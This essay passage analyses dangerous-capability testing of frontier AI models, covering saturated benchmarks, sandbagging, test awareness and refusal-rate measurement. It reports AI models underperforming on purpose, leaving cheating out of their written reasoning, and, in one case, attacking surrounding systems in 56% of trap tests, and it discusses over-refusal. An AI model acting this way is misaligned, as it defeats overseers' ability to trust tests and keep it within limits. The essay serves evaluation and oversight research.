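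Neither score shows that Astra reached Critical. The threshold requires the model to find the flaw itself, but ExploitBench provides it. The two new discoveries and the expert-led assessments are more relevant. In the assessments, when a well-protected browser opened a file, Astra broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

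The expert-led assessments come close to a full-performance test because the targets resembled real ones and the attacks worked. They are strong evidence that Astra can do some of what the definition describes. But one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts guided the model, so an outsider can't confirm from this evidence that Astra meets every part of the definition. The evidence does support the August statement, and that was enough to justify the safeguards.

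In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's abilities. The September announcement mentions outside attempts to defeat the safeguards but reports no outside tests of those abilities. This gap is less worrying than it would be if OpenAI had reported that Astra was not dangerous. A developer gains little by overstating a danger that delays its product, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release.

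### When every model passes

A rule-out test stops being useful once every new model passes it, because $s$ and $f$ in the formula for a pass are then both close to 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. Testers call such a test saturated. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy have reached this point and that the company now relies on "vibes".

The obvious response is to build a harder test. AISI plans to use test networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. But harder tests cost more to run. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that evaluators now have to inspect everything an agent did in case it took a shortcut, and that they struggle to do this because there are so many long records.

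Developers can also measure the harmful or risky outcome directly. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development for a sustained period. Its internal measures showed no such doubling when it released Opus 5.5. Unlike a set of puzzles, this measure can't saturate, but it may lag because the pace changes only after people have put the model to work. Nobody could measure weapons development in the same way.

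A developer can also assume that the model has the ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company plans as though each new model could reach High, its lower cybersecurity threshold. The developer then no longer needs a test to decide whether safeguards are needed, and can spend its effort on checking that they work. The drawback is a larger number of false passes. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems.

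### Models that hold back

A model in a rule-out test, unlike a person taking a licensing examination, could have a reason to fail, since failing may bring lighter monitoring or an earlier release. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's 2026 view that a model might do this on its own initiative or on a person's instructions.

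Even a modest chance of sandbagging considerably weakens a failed test as evidence that a model is not dangerous. In the earlier example, a fail lowered the chance of danger to 3%. If a model with the dangerous ability would deliberately fail the test one time in five, $s$ drops from 95% to 76%, and a fail lowers the chance only to 13%. Repeating the test may not help, since the model could hold back every time.

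To hold back selectively, a model has to recognise that someone is testing it. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that strong hidden abilities are unlikely, but acknowledges that hidden abilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging by having an AI model grade a random sample of 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests for signs of underperformance or refusal. The company argues that a model that held back would probably mention it at least once in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this may stop being true just when models become capable enough to cause serious trouble. AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their written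 reasoning, which gives his objection some support. If a check of 1,000 records found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of sandbagging that the grader could recognise would be about 0.3%.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to detect as tests. Business Standard describes scenarios that Anthropic builds from real internal records and supports with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic admits that its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect, and it uses other arguments for a model's safety alongside its tests.

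Test awareness also affects results that look good. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set models very hard hacking tasks and gave them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it respects the limits better, which is OpenAI's explanation, or that it recognised some of the traps.

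None of this evidence shows that a current model has hidden a dangerous ability on purpose. It does mean that when a model fails a rule-out test, evaluators need to check that it was trying, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a network. A pass doesn't need this check if the grader works, because the model has to break in to pass.

### Testing what a model will do

When a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the developer's case for releasing it depends instead on evidence that the model refuses harmful requests and that other safeguards catch what it lets through. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on building tests for such claims. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, most such testing still takes place inside the companies that make the models.

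Anthropic warns mainly about refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals but fail people in a crisis who need support. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks researchers to measure both harm and excessive refusal, much as the eye-screening trial had separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

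Without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model Anthropic compared, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Either rate alone would be misleading, since the first suggests an unusually useful model and the second an unusually careless one.

Anthropic's advice also covers the design of test conversations, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. People who want harmful information often work up to it gradually, so a model that responds safely to the first message may provide it by the fifth. Switching between multiple-choice and open questions, or reordering the options, can also change the score. Anthropic wants measurement specialists to work with experts on the particular harm. It asks developers to define what they are measuring before they test, check AI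 graders against human experts, and report the statistical uncertainty.

By these standards, some of the published evidence on Astra is thin. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no margin of error and no corresponding rate of wrongly refused legitimate requests. Sampling error is unlikely to explain an improvement this large, but the model still didn't refuse the other 8.5% of requests. The case for release therefore depends on how well the classifiers and monitoring catch those requests, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

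### Fixed marks or judgement

In their safety policies, developers mostly describe a dangerous ability and let experts decide whether the evidence shows that a model has it. They could instead set a score in advance, such as a percentage on ExploitBench, that would trigger stricter safeguards.

The cases above give good reasons to use expert judgement. A model could have reached a pass mark on ExploitBench with memorised answers, and the mark would not have shown whether Astra could break a real browser, as it did. Tests also saturate within months, so a mark that looks demanding when a company writes its policy may soon fail to distinguish between models. Experts can investigate a surprising result, as OpenAI did when it built a fresh set of flaws. They can also act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did in August.

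Critics reply that a company that interprets the evidence after seeing it can always find a reason to proceed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's 2026 policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The rewording of CB-2 illustrates the problem, even if Anthropic meant it only as a clarification.

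The dispute continued in October 2026, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objected that the new policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered by listing sacrifices it had made, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of Mythos. OpenAI's delay of Astra is further evidence that judgement doesn't always favour a quick release. These examples show that the companies have sometimes made sacrifices, but they can't show what the companies would do if the sacrifice were much larger or a rival were about to overtake them.

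The critics' argument is strongest when the result is reassuring, because the company then benefits from its own interpretation. A policy could address this by making safeguards easier to add than to remove. The developer would publish in advance the results that count as failing to rule out a danger, including the particular weaknesses it considers disqualifying. If a model reached those marks, the safeguards would apply automatically. Experts could still add safeguards to a model below the marks, but removing them from a model at or above the marks would require agreement from an outside body that had seen the full evidence. Memorised answers would sometimes trigger safeguards that a model didn't need, but that is less harmful than leaving a dangerous model without them.
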